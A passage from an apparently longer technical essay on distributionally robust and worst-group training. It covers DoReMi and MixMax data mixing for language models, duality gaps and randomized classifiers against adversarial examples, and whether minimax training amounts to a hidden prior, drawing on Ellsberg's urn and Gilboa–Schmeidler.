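If a model is a local minimum of the largest calibrated risk, then some mixture of the gradients of the groups that tie for that risk is zero. These mixtures form a convex set. If the set did not contain zero, a separating plane would give a direction in which all the tied risks fall, so the model would not be a local minimum. When the losses are convex, the zero gradient means that the model minimizes the average loss on the corresponding mixture of groups. Without convexity, the model could even be a local maximum of that average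 loss.

The second theorem extends this to infinite families of distributions, if probability can't escape to infinity and the gradients meet some regularity conditions. The distribution with zero gradient may then be only a limit of mixtures. The theorem covers training against small changes to images, where each possible way of altering the images gives a different distribution.

The third theorem is a converse, stating that any local minimum θ₀ of the average loss on a mixture is also a local minimum of the calibrated robust problem with r_g = R_g(θ₀). With these constants, the largest calibrated risk at θ₀ is zero. If a nearby model's largest calibrated risk were negative, that model would have a lower risk than θ₀ on every group and therefore a lower average loss on the mixture, which is impossible because θ₀ is a local minimum of that loss. For example, equal weights in the original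 two-group problem give the prediction 1, which is also the robust prediction when the constants are 2 and 4.

Choosing training proportions amounts to accepting certain differences in performance between groups. Słowik and Bottou think calibration constants are often a better way to express this choice, because the performance of separately trained models is a reference point. They recommend first training a separate model for each group. If one of these models performs unacceptably, group DRO can't help, since no shared model of the same kind can do better on that group than the best model trained for it alone.

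Sagawa and colleagues also used a form of calibration, adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n training examples because small groups tend to generalize worse. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Choosing a language model's training data

Developers of language models have to decide how much text to take from each source, such as web pages, code and books. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use group DRO to choose these proportions in three steps:

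1. Train a small *reference model* on default proportions.
2. Train a second small model, the *proxy*, with the group DRO algorithm. The loss for each source is the proxy's excess log loss over the reference model, counted as zero on words that the proxy predicts better.
3. Average the source weights over the proxy's training run, then train a large model on text sampled in those proportions.

The algorithm subtracts the reference model's losses as fixed baselines, because otherwise it would put more weight on text that is hard for any model to predict. Xie and colleagues found that selecting the sources hardest for the proxy, or those easiest for the reference model, did not give the same gains as using the difference between the two losses.

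Their main test used The Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. The small models had 280 million parameters and the large one had 8 billion. The weight on general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while the weight on scientific papers from arXiv fell from 11% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default proportions, and it reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% of the compute used to train the large one.

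The large model also predicted text from all 22 sources better than the default model did, including sources whose weight had fallen. A model that beats the default on every source also has a lower average loss on the default mixture, so the default model had not reached the lowest expected loss possible for a model of that design. The new proportions must therefore have helped the model learn more from a limited training run, rather than only improving some sources at the expense of others. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, and that training on the text in between also improves predictions elsewhere.

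There is little evidence that the weights were least favorable. A 1-billion-parameter proxy put most of the added weight on a different web collection, and it predicted every source worse than an ordinary model of the same size. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with this proxy's mixture weights still reached the default model's accuracy almost twice as fast.

### Later tests of DoReMi

Other researchers have found smaller or less consistent gains. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources. No existing method, including DoReMi, consistently beat equal proportions on average *perplexity*, the exponential of the log loss per word or word fragment. DoReMi's own objective is the worst excess loss, which this comparison did not test. Chen and colleagues also show that DoReMi's weight updates are equivalent to assuming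 that text from one source improves predictions only for that source. This conflicts with the transfer between sources that Xie and colleagues used to explain their results.

*DataFlex* (2026) tested the method on a model with 3 billion parameters and 6 billion *tokens* (words or word fragments). DoReMi gave the best overall perplexity of the three strategies. It also raised accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam, by 0.45 percentage points over the natural proportions, to 25.6%. This gain means little because guessing would give 25%.

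Papers proposing competing methods report other weaknesses. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), DoReMi's weights oscillate during training, and finding them takes over 87 times as much compute as with the paper's own method. *TANDEM* (2026) reports that its method performs comparably to existing methods when data are abundant and significantly better when data are scarce.

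Many newer methods look for the mixture with the best predicted performance instead of guarding against a worst case. According to *CausalMix* (2026), RegMix trains many small models on different mixtures and uses regression to predict which mixture will work best. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) replaces most of these training runs by merging existing models in different proportions. Other recent work still takes the worst-case approach. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) lists GRAPE, a 2025 method for choosing mixtures that are robust across groups of target tasks.

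### MixMax

DoReMi uses an algorithm whose guarantees require a convex loss, but a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters. *MixMax* (Thudi and Maddison, 2024) avoids this problem by letting the learner choose a prediction function directly instead of a network's parameters. Log loss and squared error are convex in the prediction, and averaging two bounded functions gives another bounded function. Thudi and Maddison prove that if the loss is also bounded, some minimizer of the average loss on the least favorable mixture is robust. If that minimizer is unique, the learner can find the mixture weights with the highest Bayes risk and then fit a model to that mixture.

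The Bayes risk is concave in the weights, as always. For log loss it is the average entropy of the label given the features, and for squared error it is the average variance. It is easy to compute for these losses because the best predictor for a mixture has an explicit formula:

f_q(x) = Σ q_g p_g(x)f_g(x) / Σ q_g p_g(x),

where f_g is the best predictor for group g and p_g(x) is the density of the features in that group. In practice, MixMax trains one model per group to estimate the f_g, then adjusts the weights by exponentiated gradient ascent on the Bayes risk. The learner can train a new model on the resulting mixture or combine the group models with the formula. In the two-group example there are no features, so the formula combines the predictions 0 and 2 into 2q, and MixMax maximizes 1 + 6q − 4q².

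Thudi and Maddison tested MixMax on sequences from three random processes with four symbols, using small transformers. They compared the mixtures by the worst-group loss of each mixture's best possible predictor. MixMax's weights did better than equal weights, DoReMi's weights and the average weights from group DRO, especially when the three processes were very different. MixMax's combined group models also did better than a model trained with group DRO. Thudi and Maddison chose every method's settings by its results on the test data, so the reported losses are probably somewhat optimistic for all of the methods.

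MixMax was also applied to XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees and has no fixed set of parameters for the group DRO algorithm to update. On tabular data about income and facial attributes, MixMax matched or exceeded the worst-group accuracy of equal group weights in every setting. The largest reported gain was 3.2 percentage points. Gains tended to be larger where separate models for each group did much better than the equally weighted model.

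When the groups differ in their features, MixMax has to estimate the densities p_g(x), which takes a lot of data if there are many features. The uniqueness condition can also fail. Suppose the learner in the two-group example can see which group each case belongs to. The Bayes risk is then 1 + 2q, so the least favorable mixture contains only the second group. Training on that mixture gives the right prediction of 2 for the second group but doesn't determine the prediction for the first. If the model predicts 2 there as well, its risk on the first group is 5. A model that predicts 0 for the first group and 2 for the second has a largest risk on either group of 3.

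## Nonconvex models: duality gaps and randomized predictors

When the loss is not convex in a model's parameters, the robust model may not minimize the average loss on any mixture of the groups.

Sagawa and colleagues show this with two training examples and one parameter between 0 and 1. The robust parameter has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every weighting of the examples selects a parameter with a worst-case loss of 1. Three models are enough to reproduce the problem:

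| Choice | Loss on the first group | Loss on the second group | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A or C by a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B is the robust single model. If the second group has weight q, the average loss is q for A, 0.6 for B and 1 − q for C. The smaller of q and 1 − q is at most 0.5, so weighted training always selects A or C. The Bayes risk peaks at 0.5, when the groups have equal weights. B's worst-case loss is 0.6, so the duality gap is 0.1.

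If we plot the models' losses as points, B lies above the segment from A to C. Neither A nor C dominates B, so B is admissible among single models, but no prior makes it a Bayes rule. Wald's theorem does not rule this out because it assumes the learner can also randomize between models, which adds the points on the segment. Choosing between A and C by a coin toss dominates B and closes the duality gap.

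The gap can be much larger with more groups. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example with k groups and k classifiers, where classifier i is always wrong on group i and always right on the others. Each classifier has a worst-case error of 1, while drawing one uniformly at random gives an error of 1/k on every group. With ten groups, the gap between the minimax and maximin values for single classifiers is 0.9.

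### A zero gradient is not a minimum

For nonconvex losses, the first theorem of Słowik and Bottou guarantees only a zero gradient on some mixture, not a minimum. They illustrate this with the losses tanh(1 + w) + εw² and tanh(1 − w) + εw², where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. For ε = 0.01, the losses are:

| Parameter w | First group | Second group | Equally weighted average |
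|---|---|---|---|
| −2.76 | −0.87 | 1.08 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2.76 | 1.08 | −0.87 | 0.10 |

The robust parameter is w = 0. Only equal weights give a zero gradient there, and w = 0 is a local maximum of the equally weighted average. Even a tiny disturbance during training on that mixture would move the parameter toward −2.76 or 2.76.

An algorithm that alternates between training and reweighting doesn't settle at w = 0 either. Suppose it starts near w = −2.76, where the second group has the higher loss. The algorithm raises that group's weight, but w stays in the left-hand valley until the weight reaches about 93%. That valley then disappears and w jumps to the right-hand valley, where the first group has the higher loss and the process reverses.

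This can't happen if both losses curve upward at the robust model, because every mixture of them then curves upward too. Słowik and Bottou conjecture that giving a network more parameters often solves the problem. They note that the loss surface along a large network's training path tends to curve upward in a few directions and be nearly flat in the rest. A larger network may also be able to lower both groups' losses at once.

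### Randomizing over models

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves a minimax theorem that doesn't require a convex loss. The theorem concerns *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. The attacker can move each input by at most a fixed distance and can't change its label. The learner chooses a probability distribution over classifiers, and the attacker knows the distribution but not which classifier is drawn from it.

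If the loss is nonnegative, bounded and upper semicontinuous in the data, and closed balls of inputs are compact, as they are for images, then the minimax and maximin values agree and a least favorable distribution exists. Zero-one loss satisfies these conditions for networks with continuous activation functions if a score exactly on the decision boundary counts as an error. A robust lottery also exists if the parameter set is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters. Without these extra conditions, lotteries can still come arbitrarily close to the minimax value.

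When Nature moves first, randomizing doesn't help the learner, because at least one classifier in the mixture does at least as well as the mixture's average. The maximin value is therefore the same whether or not the learner can randomize. Under the theorem's conditions, the duality gap for single classifiers equals the most that randomizing can lower the worst-case loss.

If a robust lottery exists, the classifiers it uses are Bayes rules for the least favorable distribution. In the three-model example, A and C both minimize the average loss under equal weights. Training on the least favorable mixture can therefore find the classifiers in the lottery but not their probabilities, as in the doctor's problem.

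Meunier and colleagues show the benefit of randomizing with examples on a line. Half have label −1 and lie at 0, and the rest have label +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each example by up to 1. One classifier predicts +1 only below −1/2, and the other only above 1/2. The attacker can make either one wrong every time, but choosing between them with a fair coin flip reduces the error to 75%. The attacker has to randomize too, because if the learner knew that all the examples at 0 would move to 1, it could use the first classifier and be wrong only half the time.

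Randomizing helps here only because both of the learner's classifiers are poor. A classifier that always predicts +1 is wrong half the time, whatever the attacker does.

Meunier and colleagues also prove that single classifiers have no gap if the loss and the set of parameters are convex. However, they cite earlier proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for zero-one loss against such attacks.

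### What lotteries cost and gain in practice

Meunier and colleagues trained lotteries of two to four networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Each network trained on images altered to fool the current lottery. The lotteries beat a single network trained against attacks by more than one percentage point in accuracy under attack, and lost no accuracy on unaltered images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Meunier and colleagues ran each setup only twice, kept the better run, and cautioned that precise conclusions were difficult to draw.

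In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later found no such advantage on CIFAR-10. Against a combination of two strong attacks, the single network scored 47.6%, and lotteries trained with the earlier method scored 47.3%. On CIFAR-100, those lotteries led by 0.5 to 1 point against the same attacks.

Xie and colleagues' method, FRAT, reached 48.5% on CIFAR-10 with two networks and 49.4% with four. Each training step took 3.19 seconds with four networks, compared with 0.72 for the single network. They prove that an idealized, continuous-time version of FRAT converges to an equilibrium, but the proof doesn't cover the discrete steps used in training.

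The tests also show how much the result depends on the attacks used in training. A randomized predictor from another method scored 53.3% against the type of attack used in its training, but only 45.0% against the combined attack. The minimax guarantee requires Nature's best response, but attacks on neural networks only approximate it.

### Averaging the predictions

A learner with several models can average their predictions instead of drawing one model at random. If the loss is convex in the prediction, the average does at least as well as the random draw under every distribution, by Jensen's inequality.

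Suppose all outcomes are 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, and the learner can't tell the groups apart. Under squared error, a model that always predicts 0 has losses (0, 1) and a model that always predicts 1 has losses (1, 0), like A and C. Picking one of them by a fair coin flip gives an expected loss of 0.5 on each group, while always predicting their average, 1/2, gives a loss of 0.25 on each. For squared error, the improvement from averaging always equals the variance of the models' predictions.

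Averaging the parameters doesn't have the same guarantee. In the tanh example, a lottery between w = −2.76 and w = 2.76 has an expected loss of 0.10 on each group, but the average parameter, w = 0, has a loss of 0.76.

Jensen's inequality doesn't help with zero-one loss, because a classifier can't output the average of two labels. A majority vote is possible, but it may do better or worse than choosing a classifier at random. In the example with k classifiers, each wrong on a different group, a vote among three or more is always right. But if the same input has label +1 in one group and −1 in the other, any vote is wrong on all of one group, while a fair coin flip is wrong half the time on each.

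Averaging and voting both run every model on every input, whereas a lottery runs only one model per input. Averaging is the better choice when the loss is convex and there is enough computing power.

### Turning a lottery into one classifier

If we draw one model and deploy it permanently, we lose the lottery's guarantee. If the coin selects A, the second group always has a loss of 1. Larsen and colleagues calculate that with k groups, a single draw has at least a 50% chance of keeping every group's error below 2k times the lottery's guaranteed level. With ten groups and a guaranteed level of 5%, that limit is 100%, so the bound is uninformative.

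One question is whether an algorithm can efficiently convert a randomized predictor into a single good deterministic classifier. This matters because the known algorithms that learn from several distributions with nearly the fewest possible samples all return randomized predictors.

For example, suppose there are three inputs, and each pair of inputs forms two groups, one with both labels +1 and the other with both labels −1. Answering at random gives an expected error of 50% on all six groups. A single deterministic classifier must give two of the three inputs the same label, so it gets every label wrong in one of that pair's groups. If there were four inputs arranged in a ring, with groups only for neighboring pairs, a classifier that alternated labels around the ring would keep every group's error at 50%.

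Whether a single classifier can match the randomized one therefore depends on whether some labeling splits every set of inputs evenly. For large collections of sets, it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where a perfect split exists from those where every labeling leaves some set badly unbalanced. Larsen and colleagues use this hardness result to prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a single classifier that is near-optimal and quick to evaluate, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomized algorithm. Their theorem holds even if the learner knows all the distributions and can perform ERM efficiently. It also rules out majority voting as a general solution.

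The proof relies on groups in which the same input has different labels. Larsen and colleagues show that an efficient conversion exists for any finite set of inputs if each input has the same label probabilities in every group. The basic idea is to draw a model separately for each input and always use that model's answer for it. When no input makes up much of any group, the good and bad draws nearly cancel out within each group. The algorithm samples the groups to identify inputs that are too common for this cancellation. For those inputs, the more likely label is the better answer in every group.

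Hospitals that see different patients but make diagnoses in the same way fit this condition. Hospitals with conflicting diagnostic standards don't.

### The order of play during training

A *local saddle point* is a point where neither player can gain from a small change. It is a possible goal for neural-network training, which proceeds in small steps, but it may not exist. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) that the game between a generator and a discriminator can lack even a local saddle point.

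Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan propose a weaker target in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019). At a *local minimax point*, Nature can't gain from a small change, and the learner can't gain from a small change once Nature has made a small adjustment in reply. For example, let the learner choose a and Nature choose b, with loss

−a² + 4ab − b².

Nature's best reply to a is b = 2a, which gives a loss of 3a², so a learner who moves first should choose a = 0, and Nature then chooses b = 0. This is not a saddle point, because the learner could lower the loss by moving a in either direction if b stayed at 0. Once Nature adjusts b to the new a, the loss rises to 3a².

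*Gradient descent ascent*, in which the learner steps down the gradient and Nature steps up it, can find this point. When both step sizes are small, the players spiral toward the point if Nature's steps are larger than the learner's, and away from it if they are smaller. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan show that, apart from some degenerate cases, local minimax points coincide with the stable limits of this method when Nature adjusts much faster than the learner.

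Group DRO problems can be degenerate because the loss is linear in the group weights. In the tanh example, w = 0 with equal weights is a local minimax point, but gradient descent ascent moves away from it at any step sizes. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020) likewise find in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* that gradient methods can reach minimax points in nondegenerate problems but often fail in general.

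Farnia and Ozdaglar's alternative is a *proximal equilibrium*, which lets the discriminator readjust near its current position before the players compare losses. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) describes proximal equilibria as ranging between two extremes. With no penalty on readjusting, the generator in effect moves first, and with an unlimited penalty the solution must be an ordinary saddle point. In the quadratic example, if the penalty is λ times the squared distance Nature moves, the point (0, 0) is a proximal equilibrium for λ up to 3. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that the optimal generator in a Wasserstein GAN, which uses an optimal-transport distance, gives a proximal equilibrium.

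Gradient steps can fail to converge to a saddle point even in a convex problem. The loss ab has its saddle point at (0, 0). When both players update at once with step size 0.1, they are about 64% farther from it after 100 steps than when they started. When they take turns, they circle it indefinitely, although the average of their positions approaches it. Sagawa and colleagues' convergence guarantee for group DRO likewise applies to the average of the parameters rather than their final values. For a nonconvex network, the averaged parameters may give a poor model.

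### Gaps in large models

The duality gap of a large network is hard to measure. Any trained model's worst-case loss is an upper bound on the minimax value. But the maximin value depends on the lowest average loss that any parameters can achieve on a mixture, and ordinary training comes with no guarantee that it has found that minimum.

Recent theory instead bounds gaps in constrained training, where a penalty for violating each constraint replaces Nature's weights. Group DRO also has this form, because the learner minimizes a ceiling L while keeping every group's risk at or below L. *LORE* (2025) trains image encoders to resist attacks while keeping their outputs close to the original encoder's. It shows that the gap would be zero if the functions the network can represent formed a convex set. For actual networks, its bound assumes that the network can closely approximate any weighted average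 of those functions. The bound supports the idea that larger networks have smaller gaps, but it doesn't measure the gap for any particular network.

The same difficulty arises in work on language models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives guarantees for maximizing a reward while limiting a cost. It notes that the problem can become nonconvex when the learner chooses a model's parameters, and leaves that case to future work. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) includes an error term for the limits of parametrized models, and this term is zero when the approximation is exact.

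"Duality gap" can also mean how far an algorithm's output is from equilibrium. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) uses the term this way for methods that adjust a language model's responses without retraining it. It proves that any such method must leave a gap proportional to the error in its model of people's preferences. This gap comes from inaccurate information, so it can exist even when the minimax and maximin values are equal.

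Nonconvexity matters less when a decision consists of many separate choices. *Beyond Token Eviction* (2026) studies how to divide a limited memory budget among the tokens a language model has read. Because only the total budget links the choices, the duality gap is at most the nonconvexity of a single token's loss, however long the text is. Worst-group training can't be split into separate choices like this, because all the groups share parameters.

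## Is worst-case training a disguised choice of prior?

When the minimax and maximin values agree and a least favorable distribution exists, the robust model is Bayes-optimal for that distribution. A critic can therefore say that a developer who trains for the worst case has chosen a prior without examining it.

### The case for a hidden prior

Learners who never solve a minimax problem also face the charge of choosing a prior in disguise. Under the conditions of Wald's complete class theorem, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules. A learner who refuses to name a prior therefore uses a rule that some Bayesian could have chosen, at least approximately, or a rule that another rule dominates.

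Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, build this reading into the theory of robust control. Their decision maker has a single approximating model and fears that it is slightly wrong. An imaginary opponent may replace it with any model within a given relative entropy of it. If it doesn't matter which of them chooses first, the robust decision is also optimal for someone who fully trusts one particular, more pessimistic model.

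Suppose an investor buys a units of an asset. Each unit returns 1 on average, with normal noise of variance 1, and holding a units costs a²/2. An investor who trusts these figures buys one unit. Now suppose the return could instead have any distribution within a relative entropy of 0.125 (in natural logarithms) of this one. Lowering the mean by h requires a relative entropy of at least h²/2, so the mean can fall to 0.5 but no further. The worst-case expected payoff is 0.5a − a²/2, which is highest at a = 0.5. An investor who believed that the mean return was 0.5 would buy the same amount.

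An investor who trusts the original model but dislikes risk, and so subtracts half the variance of the return, a²/2, from the payoff, would make the same purchases. Hansen and colleagues show that caution, pessimism and extra risk aversion also lead to the same outcomes in dynamic problems. An observer who sees only the purchases can't tell which of the three explains them.

Dynamic problems need an extra step because the worst-case shift in each period depends on the current state, such as the investor's wealth, which the investor's own choices affect. A Bayesian who thought that buying more would worsen the shift would still be playing against an opponent. Hansen and colleagues therefore let the shift depend on a second copy of the state, which evolves as it would under the robust rule and which the Bayesian can't influence. When the Bayesian chooses optimally, the two copies coincide and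 the decisions match the robust ones.

The investor can give this Bayesian interpretation only after solving the game, because the solution shows which pessimistic model would justify the decision. An ordinary Bayesian starts with a model and derives the decision from it.

### A belief that depends on the task

The implied prior also changes with things that would not change a belief. The least favorable distribution for a die with a known mean is different for log loss, the Brier score and zero-one loss, although nobody's opinion about a die should depend on how the forecast is scored. The least favorable prior for a proportion narrows when the researcher plans more trials. In worst-group training with two groups, the second group's share of the least favorable mixture rose from 75% to 100% once the model was given each case's group.

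The investor's implied belief even depends on whether they are buying or selling. Suppose they can sell units at a price of 2 each instead of buying them, with the same holding cost and ambiguity set. Higher returns now reduce the investor's profit, so the worst-case mean return is 1.5 and the investor sells 0.5 units. A Bayesian who believed the mean was 0.5, as the investor's buying decision implied, would sell 1.5 units.

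Worst-case beliefs can also change within a single problem. *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment* reports that these beliefs are inconsistent over time when part of the state is hidden. This inconsistency is related to the one that arises with sets of priors.

The charge has little content if it means only that some prior can reproduce the learner's behavior, because even an estimator that ignores the data and always returns 3 is a Bayes rule for some prior. A critic could reply that the charge was only ever about behavior, not beliefs. Nehring (2016) similarly describes the official purpose of a representation theorem as compactly redescribing a class of behaviors, not explaining them. Still, attributing a prior to a learner is informative only if the same prior also accounts for the learner's other decisions.

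### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg proposed a test of this kind in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bettor who cares only about the expected payment can bet on the color of one ball drawn from the urn. The probability of black, b, can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

| Bet | Payment if it wins | Expected payment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
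| Red | 0.95 | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| Black | 1 | b | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 0.95 | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 1 − b | 0.333 |

A bettor who uses the worst-case criterion prefers red to black, and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. A Bayesian makes the first choice only if b, the probability of black, is at most 0.317. A Bayesian makes the second only if 1 − b is at most 0.633, which means b is at least 0.367, so no single prior fits both choices.

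The minimax theorem holds in both problems, so each has a saddle point, but the least favorable priors differ. When the options are red and black, every b up to 0.317 is least favorable, and when they are the other two bets, every b from 0.367 up is. A bettor who knows something about b still makes the same two choices, as long as the range of possible values extends below 0.317 and above 0.367.

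### Preferences with a set of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, give conditions under which a person's preferences follow this pattern. Three of their axioms are standard. The person can rank all bets consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and a bet that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The other two concern mixtures, in which a lottery with known odds decides which of two bets pays out:

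- **Certainty independence.** If the person prefers one bet to another, mixing both in the same proportion with a prize that doesn't depend on the state leaves the preference unchanged.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If the person is indifferent between two bets, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

A person's preferences satisfy these five axioms exactly when the person ranks bets by their lowest expected utility over a closed, convex set of priors, for some utility function. The set is unique if the person strictly prefers at least one bet to another.

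Ordinary expected utility theory has a stronger independence axiom, which applies to mixtures with any bet. The cautious bettor in the urn example violates it. She prefers a bet on red that pays 0.95 to a bet on black that pays 1. But if each is mixed half and half with a bet on yellow that pays 1, she prefers the mixture with black. Its expected payment is 0.333 whatever the urn contains, while the mixture with red has a worst case of 0.158. The bet on yellow hedges the bet on black but not the bet on red. Gilboa and Schmeidler object to the stronger axiom because it ignores hedging.

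Their proof finds the priors with separating planes, as Wald's theorem does. For each bet, a plane gives a probability distribution under which that bet's expected utility equals the value the person assigns to it, and every other bet's expected utility is at least its assigned value. The set of priors is built from these distributions. Different bets generally have different distributions, so although one distribution describes how the person evaluates a given bet, it generally takes the whole set to describe how they evaluate all bets.

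Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that the set can also represent the possible distributions in a statistical problem. Their axioms then imply Wald's minimax criterion for losses, but not minimax regret.

### One overall plan

Suppose the same draw settles both bets. The cautious bettor's choices, red and black-or-yellow, together pay 0.95 whatever ball is drawn. Black and red-or-yellow would together pay 1, again for any ball. The cautious bettor therefore gives up a certain 0.05 by treating the bets separately.

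If the bettor instead applies the worst-case criterion to the pair, the best plan is to bet on black and on red-or-yellow, which guarantees 1. This plan is Bayes for every b from 0.317 to 0.367, including b = 1/3, which a Bayesian might choose by symmetry.

Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, argues that a person who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if maximizing expected utility under some prior, even if no single prior can represent their preferences. With finitely many states, an option that is not optimal under any prior is strictly worse, in every state, than some lottery over the other options. If such lotteries are available, nobody whose preferences respect this dominance will choose that option. The argument covers most standard models of ambiguity aversion, including Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

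The argument requires the bettor to choose one overall plan and keep to it. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two pairs of bets the bettor will face. Planning to bet on black in the first pair and red-or-yellow in the second pays 0.5 on average for every composition of the urn, compared with 0.475 for the opposite plan. But if the coin selects the first pair, black has a worst case of 0 and red has a worst case of 0.317, so a bettor who is free to reconsider will abandon the plan and bet on red.

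Ordinary trading can provide the commitment. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, consider an asset that will be worth either −1 or 1. Suppose a trader thinks the chance of 1 is between 1/4 and 3/4, so the expected value is between −0.5 and 0.5. A cautious trader who sees the price before deciding buys one unit if it is below −0.5, sells one if it is above 0.5, and otherwise does nothing. A risk-neutral Bayesian would stay out at one price at most.

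Now suppose the trader must leave an order in advance that specifies what to do at each price. If prices are uniform between −1 and 1 and carry no information about the asset's value, the order "buy below 0, sell above 0" earns 0.125 more on average than the cautious order, whether the asset turns out to be worth −1 or 1. The additional purchases and sales are equally likely, so the asset's value cancels out on average, and the trader gains by buying at lower prices than they sell at. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove in a much more general setting that any order that no prior can justify is strictly dominated by another order. If the trader has a set of priors, the prior that justifies the chosen order is a weighted average of priors in that set, or a limit of such averages, so it doesn't have to be extreme.

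Training a model is also a commitment, because it fixes one rule for all inputs in advance. But a developer who trains several models separately can end up like the bettor with two separate bets. Suppose one model's task is harder in hospital A and another's is harder in hospital B. Group DRO may then give most of the weight to hospital A for the first model and to hospital B for the second, although both models will serve the same patients. If the losses are convex, minimizing the worst-case total loss of the two models would give both the same hospital weights.

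### Experiments on hedging and commitment

Howard Raiffa suggested in 1961 that a bettor could hedge against unknown odds by tossing a coin. Suppose one urn contains 49 white and 51 red balls, and another contains 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Betting on white wins 49% of the time. Tossing a fair coin to choose between green and yellow wins 50% of the time, whatever the second urn contains.

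Here too the bettor may abandon the hedge. Once the coin has landed, they hold an ordinary bet on green or yellow and may want to switch to white or toss again. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) note that the usual mathematical framework implicitly assumes that the urn is resolved before the coin, and they consider this timing sometimes too restrictive to account for ambiguity aversion.

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested how much being able to commit to a coin bet matters. Some participants could choose a coin bet that the experimenter would carry out, while others could only imagine tossing a coin. Some also watched two videos. One explained that the coin bet wins half the time whichever color the ball is, and the other explained that the chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed. The table gives the share of participants who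 bet on white.

| Options | No videos | Both videos |
|---|---|---|
| White, green or yellow | 45% | 58% |
| White, green, yellow or the coin bet | 37% | 23% |

With 54 to 60 participants in each cell, neither change after the videos is statistically clear (p = 0.14 without the coin bet and 0.057 with it). The difference between the two groups that watched both videos is much clearer (p < 0.001), although Kuzmics and colleagues decided to test it only after seeing the data. They conclude that many people find ambiguity aversion appealing on reflection, as long as no dominating option is available.

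In their other experiment, reported in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2022), 27 participants chose in advance a single plan for how to bet after each possible pair of draws from the green and yellow urn. If a share ω of the balls are green, betting on the color of the first draw wins with probability ω² + (1 − ω)², which is at least one half. This plan is optimal under the worst-case criterion if the set contains every prior, and it is also Bayes-optimal for any prior that treats the two colors symmetrically.

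Eighteen participants chose dominated plans. The most common was to bet on the color drawn if both draws matched and on white if they differed. After mixed draws, betting on the color drawn first would have won 50% of the time instead of 49%. The sample is small, but such choices contradict both the Bayesian theory and the standard models of ambiguity aversion. They are evidence about how people decide, but they don't settle which criterion someone who can commit to a plan should use.

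### A blend of coins is not a prior over coins

Calling the implied distribution a "prior" can also be a mistake, because in DRO it is usually a distribution over examples, while a prior would be a distribution over such distributions. The difference matters once the learner sees data, as it did for the doctor with records from one town.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time. If a learner blends the two possibilities equally into a single coin, the blend has a heads rate of 0.5. The learner still predicts 0.5 after three heads, because the tosses of a single known coin are independent. A Bayesian with an even prior over the two coins also starts at 0.5. But three heads have probability 0.729 under one coin and 0.001 under the other, so the Bayesian's next prediction is

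(0.729 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.1)/0.730 ≈ 0.90.

*Risk ambiguity and misspecification* emphasizes that Bayesian learning depends on keeping likelihoods (the probability of the data for each parameter) separate from priors over the parameters. Blending the coins merges the likelihoods with the prior and leaves nothing to learn. Under log loss, the blended forecast's loss stays at 1 bit per toss, while the Bayesian's average loss falls toward 0.47 bits.

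Each forecast is robust in a different game. If Nature must pick one coin and keep it, the even prior over the coins is least favorable, by symmetry. If Nature may switch coins before each toss, it can make the tosses fair and independent, and no forecast can guarantee a loss below 1 bit per toss. Whoever sets up the problem has to decide whether Nature can switch coins.

The same decision arises when developers train a network to predict from context. If each training sequence comes from one coin, the best possible network predicts heads with probability 0.90 after three heads. If the developers shuffle tosses of both coins together, it predicts heads with probability 0.5, although the overall share of heads is the same. For a model that treats every example separately, the grouping of tosses makes no difference, and worst-case training is a disguised choice of training distribution, not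 of a prior over distributions.

### Judgment in the ambiguity set

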